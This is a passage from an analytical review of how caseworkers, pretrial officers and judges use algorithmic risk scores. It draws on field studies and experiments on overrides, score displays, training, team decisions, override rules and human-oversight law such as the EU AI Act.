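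Some officers overrode recommendations to release people charged with rape or child sexual abuse, even when the defendant had no criminal record. They worried about how release would look and who would be held responsible for a new crime. One preferred to advise detention and leave any release to the judge: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". Prosecutors had blamed officers in another agency so often that the agency began printing a disclaimer on its reports that the software had generated the recommendation.

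These Virginia officers seem to have had no protection from blame, unlike the Kentucky judges in Albright's account, because prosecutors treated the recommendation as the officers' own. Whether a recommendation protects someone probably depends on whom others see as its author. For these officers, following a recommendation to release could be riskier than departing from it, the opposite of what McLaughlin and Spiess assume.

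Other officers had different reasons. One advised detaining a homeless heroin user because she thought he would die if released, although the tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses. Another never overrode the tool because he believed it worked best when officers applied it exactly as designed.

### Changing the inputs

Staff can sometimes get a different recommendation without overriding the tool, by changing the answers they enter. One Virginia officer told Riley that he would change the answers on employment or drug history when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually didn't. When it did, he sometimes kept the new answer if he thought it was justified.

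Vague questions make this easy, and they also cause unintended differences between officers. In one Virginia office, an officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague required 30 and excluded odd jobs. Some defendants had no score because jail staff had not arranged the interview, and a judge could take the missing score to mean that the defendant had refused to cooperate.

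This is a problem for researchers as well as courts, because it can bias comparisons of defendants on either side of a cut-off. If officers move the defendants they favour across the cut-off, the two groups will differ in the ways that officers care about, and researchers won't be able to see this in the records.

Staff have a stronger reason to adjust inputs when payments depend on them. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Saxena and Guha spent two years at a private agency in Wisconsin that manages cases for the state, observing 80 meetings and interviewing 20 people. The agency's caseworkers fill in CANS, a 104-item assessment of a foster child's needs and strengths. CANS describes the child's present state and does not predict an outcome, so it is not a risk score. But the state uses the answers to recommend services, choose the type of foster home and set the foster parents'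 pay.

In an earlier study of the same child welfare system, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena et al., 2021), 17 of 20 interviewees brought up pay when discussing the tool. Foster parents are paid more for children with greater needs, so caseworkers exaggerated children's problems to keep good foster parents from giving up placements. Some foster parents demanded the same pay they had received for their last child. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to raise the scores without attracting attention.

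Staff also altered scores for other reasons. One child became severely depressed every winter, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. CANS covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the child's scores in advance. They also changed scores when the tool recommended a residential centre that had no free places.

Many of these changes probably helped the child. But foster parents would lose income if the child recovered, because the child would score lower at the next six-monthly assessment. The agency's data also stopped reflecting what children needed. If a developer later trained a model on that data, it would partly learn which caseworkers had been trying to keep a placement from ending.

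Allegheny's designers were therefore right that staff may manipulate a tool they understand. But the Wisconsin caseworkers manipulated theirs mainly because of what depended on the result, and hiding the formula would not have removed that motive.

### Whether staff resist algorithms on principle

The best evidence for explaining all this as professionals defending their territory comes from the police and the courts, which Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin (2021) studied in *Technologies of Crime Prediction*. Riley cites their work, along with an earlier article by Christin, for examples of police officers who ignored the places software had picked out for patrols, or who interfered with the antennae on their cars so that managers could not listen in. The second example, at least, looks more like an objection to surveillance by managers than to prediction.

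Dasha Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) is about judges in Pennsylvania who disregarded a sentencing tool. The tool, available to courts there since July 2020, uses facts such as age, gender and earlier convictions to predict reoffending. For people at low or high risk, it recommends only that the judge seek more information, usually a report on the defendant's background. Riley cites Pruss's study as evidence that local customs and the way information reaches staff can explain why people disregard a tool. A judge who already orders these reports when she thinks she needs them would have little use for the tool, whatever she thought of algorithms. Probation officers had also criticised it as a waste of time and resources.

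In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues found no resistance on principle among caseworkers, who opened the score when the procedure required it and took extreme scores seriously. The researchers suggest this may be because the tool was new, or because caseworkers have less job security and status than judges and so are less able to resist.

The Wisconsin agency provides a more direct test, because the same staff used two tools. Most of them disliked CANS, but many valued 7ei, an assessment based on the effects of trauma that the agency had designed itself. Staff scored each case on seven topics in a meeting with experienced colleagues, and used the results to follow a family's progress. The two tools differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered, and 7ei made no predictions. But the staff who valued 7ei presumably did not oppose formal scoring as such.

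Kawakami and colleagues describe design workshops in Denmark in which Naja Holten Møller and others brought job-placement caseworkers together with data scientists. The data scientists concentrated on predicting long-term unemployment, but here too the caseworkers wanted quite different kinds of help with their decisions.

Screeners in Allegheny disagreed about the tool. One hated it and thought it should have no role. Others found it useful when they were unsure or in a hurry. One of them said it helped her check her prejudices, for instance when a caller complained about a dirty house and she could not tell whether she was reacting to a danger or to the way the family lived.

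These studies may understate hostility to the tools, because the people most opposed may have left their jobs or declined to take part. Saxena and Guha sought out experienced staff in an agency where most case managers leave within two years.

Some Allegheny staff objected on principle to what the tool predicts, which is the chance that a child will be removed from the family within two years. They thought their job was to decide whether a child was safe now, and that the chance of removal was the wrong basis for an investigation. One added that the agency's own involvement raises that chance, since only the agency can remove a child. Making the tool more accurate would not address this objection, but having it predict a different outcome might.

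## Tests of how the score is shown

Some of the trouble staff have with risk scores comes from how the scores are displayed. Allegheny's screeners could not see what had produced a score, and caseworkers in Douglas County called a score of 8 neutral although the risk behind it was low. A new display costs much less than a new model, so designers have proposed many. They have often tested them by asking staff whether the displays are helpful, which is a weak test because people can like a display that makes their decisions worse.

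### Listing the reasons for a score

The most popular idea is to list the facts that raised or lowered a family's score. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, describe a program that does this, which they designed with child protection screeners in Larimer County, Colorado. It uses SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the facts behind it. For a model that adds up weighted facts, and if we treat those facts as independent, each contribution is

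$$b_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $b_j$ is the weight of fact $j$, $x_j$ is its value for this child and $\bar{x}_j$ is the average among all reported children. An invented explanation might look like this:

| Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting point (a child who is average on every factor) | −2.5 |
| Child is under one year old | +0.6 |
| A parent has been to court before | +0.4 |
| Family has 2 earlier referrals (average: 5) | −0.3 |
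| Both parents' dates of birth are missing | −0.2 |
| Total | −2.0 |

The logistic formula turns a total of −2.0 into a 12% chance of removal, compared with 8% for the average child.

Each earlier referral adds 0.1 in this model, but a caseworker could easily misread the table as showing that two referrals make a child safer. With no referrals, the contribution would be −0.5 and the risk 10%. The contribution of two referrals is negative only because most reported families have more. Zytek explains in *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) that a screener who sees this may stop trusting a model that is working correctly.

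The missing dates of birth are a different problem. A screener who tested Sibyl saw a similar entry and, rightly, could not imagine how it protected anyone. The agency may have fewer details about families it has hardly dealt with. If a clerk filled in the dates, the score would rise, but the child would be in no more danger.

Mistaking a factor for a cause is more serious when staff can act on the factor. Suppose drug treatment raises the score because the parents who attend it have had a drug problem. A caseworker might then hold treatment against a parent, or hesitate to recommend it. Larimer's screeners asked the researchers for explanations of what could change to reduce a child's risk. The model cannot provide them because it captures which facts are associated with removal, not what would prevent it.

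A list of factors could also help caseworkers avoid counting the same information twice, for example by showing that the score already includes a family's earlier referrals. This seems to me the best argument for such lists, but the Sibyl study did not test it.

### What the Sibyl study measured

Before they built the program, Zytek and colleagues watched 19 screeners, in three teams, discuss old referrals with their scores. The teams often disregarded a score that surprised them. When the researchers asked one team whether a low score had made them reconsider, the team said no, they were just surprised it was so low. Another team went back to the family's history to find out why a score was so high.

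Thirteen screeners then tried Sibyl on up to seven cases each, as did 12 data and social scientists with no screening experience. They could look at the list of factors, change a fact to see its effect on the score, see what had happened to children in past cases with the same score, or read which factors generally affected the model's scores most.

| Display | Helpful to screeners (73 case reviews) | Helpful to non-experts (75 case reviews) |
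|---|---|---|
| Factors behind this score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Changing facts to see the effect | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Past children with the same score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Model's most important factors | 0% | 0% |

These are shares of case reviews, although Zewe reports the first figure as the share of *screeners* who found the list useful.

The screeners clearly liked the list, but we don't know if it helped them decide. Nobody in the study saw the score without the extra displays, so we can't compare decisions made with and without them. The researchers had also paired real allegations with computer-generated family records, so the decisions couldn't be checked against what later happened to a real child. This pairing may also have affected trust, since confusion or discrepancies in the displayed information came up in two answers.

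Screeners most often said they trusted a prediction because the score agreed with their own intuition. Dutch police officers behaved in much the same way in Selten and colleagues' experiment. An explanation will change few decisions if it mainly reassures people who already agree with the score.

The non-experts said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One non-expert did not understand a case at all and so deferred to the model completely. This is another reason to be careful with experiments on online workers, who may rely on a score because they have little else to base a decision on.

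The study did lead to some sensible changes. The first version listed more than 400 factors, most of which had almost no effect. The final version shows ten unless the user asks for more, combines overlapping factors such as a child's age and age group, and replaces entries like "child has siblings: false" with ordinary statements.

In 2021 the team planned to measure Sibyl's effect on decisions in real cases. The Colorado trial had to drop its planned test of explanations.

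### Displays that staff only imagined

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed ten possible changes to Allegheny's tool with 12 screeners and supervisors. Six of the eight who considered a list of factors found it helpful. The design with this list also named things the tool could not take into account, which might help a worker justify an override to her supervisor.

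They wanted more detail than most such lists contain. One screener objected to the entry "this is the mother's fourth referral" because all four calls could be about the same incident, or could come from two people reporting each other in a feud. She thought a worker would need to open those reports to know what the number meant.

All eight who considered it wanted to be able to adjust the inputs, for instance to remove a dead relative or a father's prison term from ten years ago. They also suggested safeguards, such as showing supervisors both the original and the adjusted score and requiring a written reason for the change.

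In Larimer, screeners could change facts and see how the score changed, but they found this helpful in only 16% of case reviews. The Allegheny workers wanted something different, because they wanted to correct the score, not just experiment with it. But people are also more enthusiastic about a tool before they have had to use it in a ten-minute meeting. And if a screener removes every fact she considers irrelevant, the score will probably end up close to her initial opinion.

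Staff also disagreed about whether seeing similar past cases would help. Six of nine Allegheny workers thought it would be at least somewhat useful, while one supervisor asked why she should care about a neighbour's case when it had nothing to do with this family. Larimer's screeners worried that showing past cases would lead to biased or self-fulfilling decisions, and the researchers left them out of the test.

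### Explanations in European job centres

*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with professionals at a public employment service in the European Union. From October 2019 to June 2020, counsellors who registered a new job seeker saw a model's rating of that person's risk of long-term unemployment (low, medium or high) and the probability behind it. They could keep the rating or replace it with their own. The 79 counsellors in three job centres also saw six factors behind the rating, while the 77 in three other centres did not.

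*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment with the same design, in which the program chose factors according to the rating. For a medium rating, it listed three factors that had raised the risk and three that had lowered it. For a high rating, all six had raised the risk, and for a low rating, all six had lowered it. A counsellor who doubted a high rating would therefore have found nothing in the list to support those doubts.

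Wan and colleagues found that counsellors made worse decisions when the list included a factor whose role conflicted with their beliefs. They think the conflict draws attention to that factor and away from everything else. For example, a counsellor who doesn't believe that age matters much may spend her time questioning "aged 52" at the top of the list and overlook a four-year gap in the job seeker's work history.

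This is more informative than a satisfaction survey, but the experiment assigned only six centres. There are 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if the three with explanations had all done worse than the others, there would be a one in 20 probability of that happening by chance. According to the 2022 paper, counsellors in different centres are comparable, and differences between centres are very unlikely to explain the results. The pandemic also began during the experiment and may have hit some local job markets harder than others. The finding concerns explanations that contradict a counsellor's beliefs, so it does not mean that explanations make decisions worse on average.

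### Showing how uncertain a score is

A 14% chance of removal already reflects uncertainty about what will happen to the child, while a range such as 8% to 24% shows how uncertain the 14% itself is. If 14% is still the best estimate, a team that has to decide immediately should usually make the same decision with or without the range. The range is useful mainly if it prompts the team to find out more.

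When Kawakami and colleagues showed Allegheny staff a sketch with a probability curve drawn over the score, some said a wide curve would make them read the file more carefully. Two said they would use only the peak, and another expected the curve to confuse her. One screener wrongly thought the curve's width depended on whether investigators had confirmed the earlier reports.

Staff were more interested in a note explaining why a case was unusual, for example because the report named no perpetrator. One recalled a child with serious behavioural problems who got a low score because another county had provided the services. From a note that records might be missing, a screener would know what to look for, which they couldn't learn from a curve. Such a note might also have helped during Allegheny's software fault, when the tool treated missing records as zeros. But staff were giving opinions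 about sketches, and the study did not measure any decisions. A developer could go further and withhold the score in unusual cases.

The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues illustrates how uncertain a score can be, though outside social services. The researchers built two models in the same way, but trained one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models had similar AUCs in one validation test (86.9% and 87.8%), but their scores for the same applicant differed by an average of 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores at random, with no indication of this uncertainty.

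Where the scores differed, the university admitted 4.4% of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one (p = 0.21). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.1. A rise of 1.1 points from 4.0% would increase an applicant's chances of admission by more than a quarter.

The paper's breakdown by the size of the difference also seems to contain a sign error. Where the first model's score was three points higher, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants when officers saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower. The paper lists this as a negative effect of the higher score, although by its own definition the effect is positive. Combining the admission rates it reports gives these results:

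| Difference between scores | Applicants | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| 2 points | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| 3 points | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 4–6 points | 1,782 | 3.5% | 2.8% |

The higher score seems to have helped applicants when the difference was two or three points, but not when it was larger. Much of this pattern may be noise, because a larger difference would probably have helped at least as much if officers were following the score. The experiment is still good evidence that officers did not simply copy the score, but weaker evidence that the score had no effect on their decisions.

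The officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have understood that it was imprecise and discounted small differences. The university had presented it as a rough signal of where to direct attention. If the second explanation is right, telling staff how to interpret a score may be as effective as showing its uncertainty on the screen.

### Deciding before seeing the score

People who see a number before making a judgment tend to give answers close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. An obvious remedy is to have them commit to an answer before they see the number.

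Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think, in *To Trust or to Think*. Online participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a good reason not to choose a display by what users like.

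In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato, Shreya Chappidi and others ran a later test with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. Deciding first may therefore replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

Which of these is worse depends on how often the tool is right when workers disagree with it. If the tool is right in 70 of 100 disagreements and the worker is right in the other 30, a worker who follows the tool in 80 of them, but can't tell when it is right, will make $0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 30 = 62$ correct decisions on average. If deciding before she sees the score makes her follow it in only 60, she will make 54. If the tool is right in just 30 of the disagreements, the same change raises her total from 38 to 46.

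Child protection staff often form a view before they see the score. Allegheny's screeners have usually made an initial assessment by the time they run the tool, although they make their recommendation only after seeing the result. Douglas County's procedure and the New Zealand exercise also had staff make their own judgment first. None of these studies compared staff who judged first with staff who saw the score at the start, so we can't tell how much the order mattered. Douglas County's teams usually looked for flaws in a score that contradicted them, perhaps partly because they had already told each other what they thought. An agency could test the effect of the order fairly cheaply by having the software show the score at the beginning of some discussions and at the end of others.

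### Written warnings

Courts have tried to prevent over-reliance on risk scores with warnings. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing if the report containing it included written warnings. These must state, among other things, that the company keeps its formula secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies have questioned how it classifies minority offenders.

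Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. The 878 participants, American laypeople who had served on juries, judged past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed their risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Neither simpler wording nor telling participants that the predictions were not very accurate made any real difference.

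Participants became less likely to follow the advice when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, but they mostly departed from it when it was closer to the truth. Guo and colleagues call this problem discrimination loss. A general warning can make people trust a score less, but it gives no information about which defendants' scores are wrong.

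The experiment tested bail decisions rather than the sentencing decisions covered by the court's ruling, and judges may respond differently from former jurors. Judges also see the same warning in every report. They might take it more seriously than participants in an online study, but they seem more likely to soon stop reading it.

### Numbers, labels and recommendations

In the county Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 15 out of 20 meant a 14% chance of foster placement, a lower risk than the score suggests. Showing both numbers did not solve the problem, because teams there and in Douglas County discussed only the score. Designers could leave out the score and show only the probability, though how the probability is worded matters too.

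Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a hypothetical patient. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41% refused to discharge him. When they read that such patients had a 20% chance of becoming violent, only 21% refused. The risk was identical, but the first wording probably made it easier to picture the people who would get hurt. The study tested professionals, but they worked in psychiatry and were not deciding a real case.

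Labels such as "low" and "high" are easier to understand than either, but they hide differences within a category and exaggerate differences at its edges. If a dashboard labelled scores of 15 and 20 both "high", a team that relied on the label would treat a 14% risk like a 48% risk. Professionals seem to respond to labels. Kentucky's judges did so at the line between low and moderate risk, and screening teams did so less consistently at the edges of their dashboard's colour bands.

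A label also hides a policy choice. Whoever sets the cutoff for "high" at 15 partly decides how many families the agency should investigate, even if the screen doesn't mention investigations. Staff who see a probability instead can at least apply their own threshold, although the teams in Colorado apparently didn't.

Recommendations make this choice explicit, and there is better evidence, notably from Kentucky, that they change what professionals do. But Kentucky's recommendation and Allegheny's defaults also changed who might be blamed for a mistake, or how much work it took to disagree. An agency may not get the same effect if it rewords the screen but leaves its override rules unchanged.

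## Training, team discussion and rules for overriding

An agency can change how staff use a risk score without changing the model or how the score is displayed. It can train staff, tell them how earlier cases ended, have them decide in teams, or make them justify departures from the score. Agencies usually introduce several of these measures together, so there is little evidence on what each one contributes.

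### Practising on cases

Allegheny County held a three-hour training session before it introduced its tool in 2016. According to Cheng and Chouldechova's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), the session explained what risk modelling is, how developers had built the county's model and how well it predicted. Staff may have learned much less about how to use a score in a difficult case. Researchers who later interviewed hotline staff found that workers had had little or no opportunity to learn how to work with the tool (*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, 2022).

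Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, tested a more practical kind of training in a randomized online experiment. Novices practised screening child maltreatment reports with the help of an AI's prediction. They could work through cases faster than on the job, and no real family depended on their decisions. They also had case narratives that the model had not used.

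The researchers define "critical use" as weighing a prediction against relevant information that isn't available to the model. They argue that accuracy is a poor test of this skill in child protection, because the outcome a model predicts doesn't match what workers are trying to achieve. They therefore looked at when participants disagreed with the AI and how participants explained their decisions.

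With practice, the novices came to disagree with the AI in much the same pattern as experienced workers. Their explanations showed that they had used the narratives to learn when to rely on the prediction.

This is encouraging if experienced workers are a good model to copy, but Cheng and Chouldechova give some reason to doubt that they are. They studied decisions in Allegheny from December 2016 to December 2019 and compared "senior" screeners, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool arrived, with "junior" screeners, who had handled at least 300 but had never worked without it. Senior screeners investigated more often than junior ones when the displayed score and the facts of the case were similar. The junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely.

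The software fault that produced wrong scores made it possible to test whether the senior screeners' independence was useful. Screeners as a whole partly made up for scores that were too low, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience made them better at this. A novice could therefore learn to disagree with the score as a veteran does without getting better at spotting a wrong one. The comparison is inconclusive because senior screeners learned the job without a score, have done it for longer and are the ones who didn't quit, and any of these could explain why they differ from junior screeners.

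Before the Colorado trial, staff went through examples in which the law and the new allegation outweighed the score. That lesson is important, but the examples are easy cases and give no guidance on how much weight an undecided team should give a score of 15.

The trial also can't show whether the examples helped, because the same pool of workers handled families with and without a visible score. Grimon and Mills report that workers knew the risk did not rise evenly with the score, yet they still didn't seem to discuss the probabilities. Practice in converting scores to probabilities might have worked better than telling workers that the risk rose unevenly.

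### Lessons on where a model fails

A short lesson can also show people which predictions to doubt. In a method MIT News described in January 2022, Hussein Mozannar and other MIT researchers gradually introduce people to a model so they can see its strengths and weaknesses for themselves before they start working with it. General warnings, such as the one Wisconsin courts require, don't show people which predictions to doubt.

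Child protection agencies have difficulty finding cases where the risk score was wrong to use in training. If an agency closed a report and nobody called again, it doesn't know whether the low score was right. But it does know about some gaps in the data. A trainer could show staff a family whose records are in another county, or a high score that comes mostly from a father who no longer has any contact with the child. Staff could learn to recognise these cases without knowing how they ended.

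Practice with a model may also teach people the task itself. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) examines this in cancer diagnosis, distinguishing AI help during training from AI help with the case at hand. It argues that the two should work best together, because learners who come to understand the task better in training will be better able to judge each prediction later.

Teaching people with a model's predictions suits cancer diagnosis better than child protection, because a biopsy can usually show whether the model was right. A trainee who learns from a model trained on past decisions to remove children from their homes might pick up the agency's old habits, both good and bad.

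The timing of training also matters. Wang and Baiocchi suggest that agencies can learn how to improve a tool, or the routines around it, by measuring the effect of first use separately from the effect of long use. If decisions get worse when staff first see a score and then recover, staff probably need a better introduction to the tool. If decisions improve at first and then decline, perhaps because staff have started accepting or ignoring every score, a refresher course a year later would make more sense.

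### Learning how cases ended

People usually get better at prediction by finding out whether they were right, but hotline staff seldom find out. They pass the family on to an investigator, and a prediction that a child will be removed from home within two years may take two years to test. By then the worker may have changed jobs or forgotten the case.

The feedback a child protection worker receives is lopsided. Suppose she closes 100 reports, and ten of those children are being abused. If someone calls again about four of them, she may learn of those four mistakes, but she will not learn of the other six or be told that she was right about the remaining 90. A bail judge never discovers that a detention was needless, so he may become steadily harsher if he learns only from the cases he can observe.

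Even when the outcome is known, it is weak evidence of whether a single decision was sensible. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of two loan applicants who look identical, one of whom defaults while the other repays. The paper, like Guo and colleagues, favors judging the choice to follow a tool by what was known at the time.

People tend to react to individual results. Wang and Baiocchi cite work by Jessie Yang and others (2021) on how people adjust their trust in an algorithm after each good or bad result. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the weaker bail judges released fewer people after hearing a single shocking case. So an agency that messaged its staff whenever a closed case went wrong might make their decisions worse.

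Feedback on many similar decisions would be more useful, but it can take hundreds of them to show whether overrides are justified. Suppose an agency should investigate when the risk of harm is above 25%. One worker has had 50 low-scoring families investigated because a new adult had moved in, and investigators found harm in 15 of them. That is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 44%, so the true rate could be below 25%. If the whole office had made 500 such overrides and found harm in 150, the interval would be about 26% to 34%. The office could then be fairly confident that a new adult in the home is a good reason to investigate despite a low score.

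This works only for decisions to investigate. To learn about overrides in the other direction, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of the reports that staff wanted to close, which would mean visiting some families it believes to be safe.

Researchers have tested feedback in child protection, but on a task without a risk score. In *Experience and Long‐Term Training Effects in Simulated Child Sexual Abuse Interviews*, 31 child protection workers and 35 students each interviewed four computer-generated children. Half of the participants received feedback after each interview. Feedback improved the quality of the interviews, which had not declined substantially when the participants returned four months later. By contrast, Michael Lamb and colleagues (2002) found that the performance of interviewers in real investigations fell soon after the feedback stopped.

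Feedback is easier to give on an interview than on a screening decision, because an expert can recognise a leading question as soon as someone asks it. But a trainer can also spot some mistakes with risk scores straight away, without knowing what happened to the child. For example, the trainer could give staff an old report, check whether they raised their estimate because of earlier reports that the score already included, and correct this double counting.

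### Several people and one score

In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a team of about five heard the full account of the allegation before one of them, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. They then talked until they reached a unanimous decision.

Teams can do better than individuals if their members make different mistakes. If five people are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if all five follow the same scoring tool, and it is right 70% of the time, the team will also be right only 70% of the time, and its members may feel more confident because everyone agreed.

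*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu and colleagues, 2023) found some support for this worry. In the experiment, people predicted reoffending with an AI's help, either alone or in groups. The groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether or not it was right. But they were more confident when they overturned a wrong recommendation, and their decisions were fairer by a measure that compares accuracy across groups of defendants.

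Grimon and Mills report that the Colorado tool improved equity more when larger teams used it, but the evidence for this is weaker. The trial randomly assigned which families had a visible score, so the effect of the score within large teams is an experimental result. But it did not randomly assign team size, and the county chose who attended each day. If larger teams met on quieter days or included more experienced people, those differences could explain the result. Most of the trial's equity estimates were also too imprecise to be statistically significant, and dividing the sample by team size makes them even less precise.

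The two studies also measured different things. Chiang and colleagues compared the accuracy of predictions for different defendants, while Grimon and Mills measured gaps in children's health and in how often the agency investigated them. Neither study shows that adding a sixth person to a team of five would help an agency.

Requiring a unanimous decision may matter as much as the size of the team. The rule lets one uneasy caseworker keep the discussion going, as happened in Douglas County when a team reconsidered a child's unexplained cuts, but it also favors the most stubborn member. An agency could test the rule by letting some teams decide by majority.

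Teams also take a lot of staff time. Five people who spend 12 minutes on a report use an hour between them, while an Allegheny screener takes 25 to 35 minutes, on average, to answer a call, gather the information and finish the report for her supervisor. A county without enough staff for teams could have a second worker read only the difficult reports, before seeing the score or the first worker's opinion.

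### Reasons, approval and limits

Agencies often require staff to explain an override in writing or get a supervisor's approval, and some monitor how often staff override the tool. All of these make overriding harder, but whether that improves decisions depends on which overrides staff give up.

Suppose staff override a tool 100 times. In 40 cases they have a strong reason and are right 80% of the time. In the other 60 they have only a hunch and are right 40% of the time. A new rule then reduces the number of overrides to 45. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the results might look like this:

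| | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 56 | 44 | +12 |
| With the rule, staff mostly drop hunches (35 strong reasons and 10 hunches remain) | 45 | 32 | 13 | +19 |
| With the rule, staff drop overrides at random | 45 | 25 | 20 | +5 |

A manager who monitors only the number of overrides would see 45 in both cases and could not tell whether the rule had helped. Staff who have to defend their overrides to a supervisor may well drop the weaker ones. But they may also drop good ones that are hard to put into words, or that they fear will be held against them. Some Allegheny staff said they had investigated families against their own judgment for this reason.

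None of the trials in working agencies compared different override rules, so the evidence is indirect. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff rightly overrode many erroneous scores while the approval rule was in force. The rule evidently did not stop staff from using their judgment, but we don't know whether they would have done better or worse without it.

Agencies don't seem to need strict rules just to get staff to look at a score. Colorado's managers encouraged teams to consult it, and teams did so most of the time, though nobody faced professional consequences for ignoring it. The Swiss caseworkers, who also had full discretion, mostly ignored their system. Colorado's teams may have looked more often because checking the score was a routine step in their meetings. Another agency could add that step without restricting anyone's discretion.

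There is a good case for treating harsher and more lenient overrides differently, because an agency that worries most about missed cases should require stronger grounds for closing a report against the tool's advice than for investigating one. Allegheny's rule fits this reasoning because it requires a supervisor's approval only for closing a high-scoring report. Virginia's guideline that pretrial officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations does not distinguish between the two kinds of override.

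A limit on the override rate can also discourage correct overrides. An officer who overrides 20 of 100 recommendations breaks Virginia's guideline even if 16 of those overrides are right, but overriding ten is within the guideline even if only two are right.

Written reasons may be more useful than limits, because an agency can group them and find out which kinds tend to prove sound. That requires someone to read them, and Allegheny's staff doubted that anyone did. Rules that ask for reasons only when staff disagree with the tool also leave decisions that agree with it unexamined. In Douglas County, researchers never saw a team question a score that supported its decision. Also reviewing a random sample of cases where the team and the tool agreed might reveal mistakes they shared.

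### Laws that rely on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues against relying on such safeguards. Green, who ran the online experiments on bail and loans with Yiling Chen, reviewed 41 policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and some require officials to play a meaningful part in the decision.

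Green argues that these policies assume people can correct an algorithm's mistakes, an ability they have not shown. In experiments, people often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, and their overrides frequently make decisions worse. A policy that relies on overrides may therefore do harm by reassuring the public about a faulty tool and letting the agency and the developer blame the worker when something goes wrong.

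He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review this justification before the agency adopts the tool.

Evidence from working agencies partly counters this argument. Allegheny's screeners investigated many families whose scores were mistakenly low. In Colorado, children seem to have come to less harm when teams had a score and could disregard it. The teams also did at least about as well as the algorithm would have alone. Unlike most participants in online studies, these professionals had information the model lacked.

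Other field evidence supports Green. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the bail judges in their city did worse than the algorithm, even though the judges had information it lacked. Whether people can oversee a tool therefore seems to depend on who they are, what they know and how they work. This weakens Green's claim that people generally cannot oversee these tools, but strengthens his case for requiring evidence from each agency.

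Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

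The high-risk list includes certain tools for courts and tools that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. It does not name child protection hotlines, so whether a screening score counts as high-risk could depend on how an agency uses it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

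Article 14 is more specific than many of the policies Green criticised, but an organisation could meet much of it on paper with a manual, a training course and an override button. Awareness of over-reliance is not enough by itself. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača warned former jurors about the limits of a risk score, the jurors' bail decisions did not change.

An agency could learn much more by testing its own staff. It could give them old reports to screen and change the scores on a randomly chosen half. The Allegheny fault changed scores by accident, but the main problem with that data is that the families with wrong scores differed from the rest. Choosing reports at random would avoid this. If 20 workers each screened 30 reports, the agency could estimate the effect of wrong scores on the share of reports investigated, with a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points, or somewhat more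 because each worker's decisions tend to be similar.

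## Changing what the model predicts and when it advises

Staff training and override rules leave the score unchanged. Developers can also change what the model predicts, or set the tool to give no advice where it is unlikely to help.

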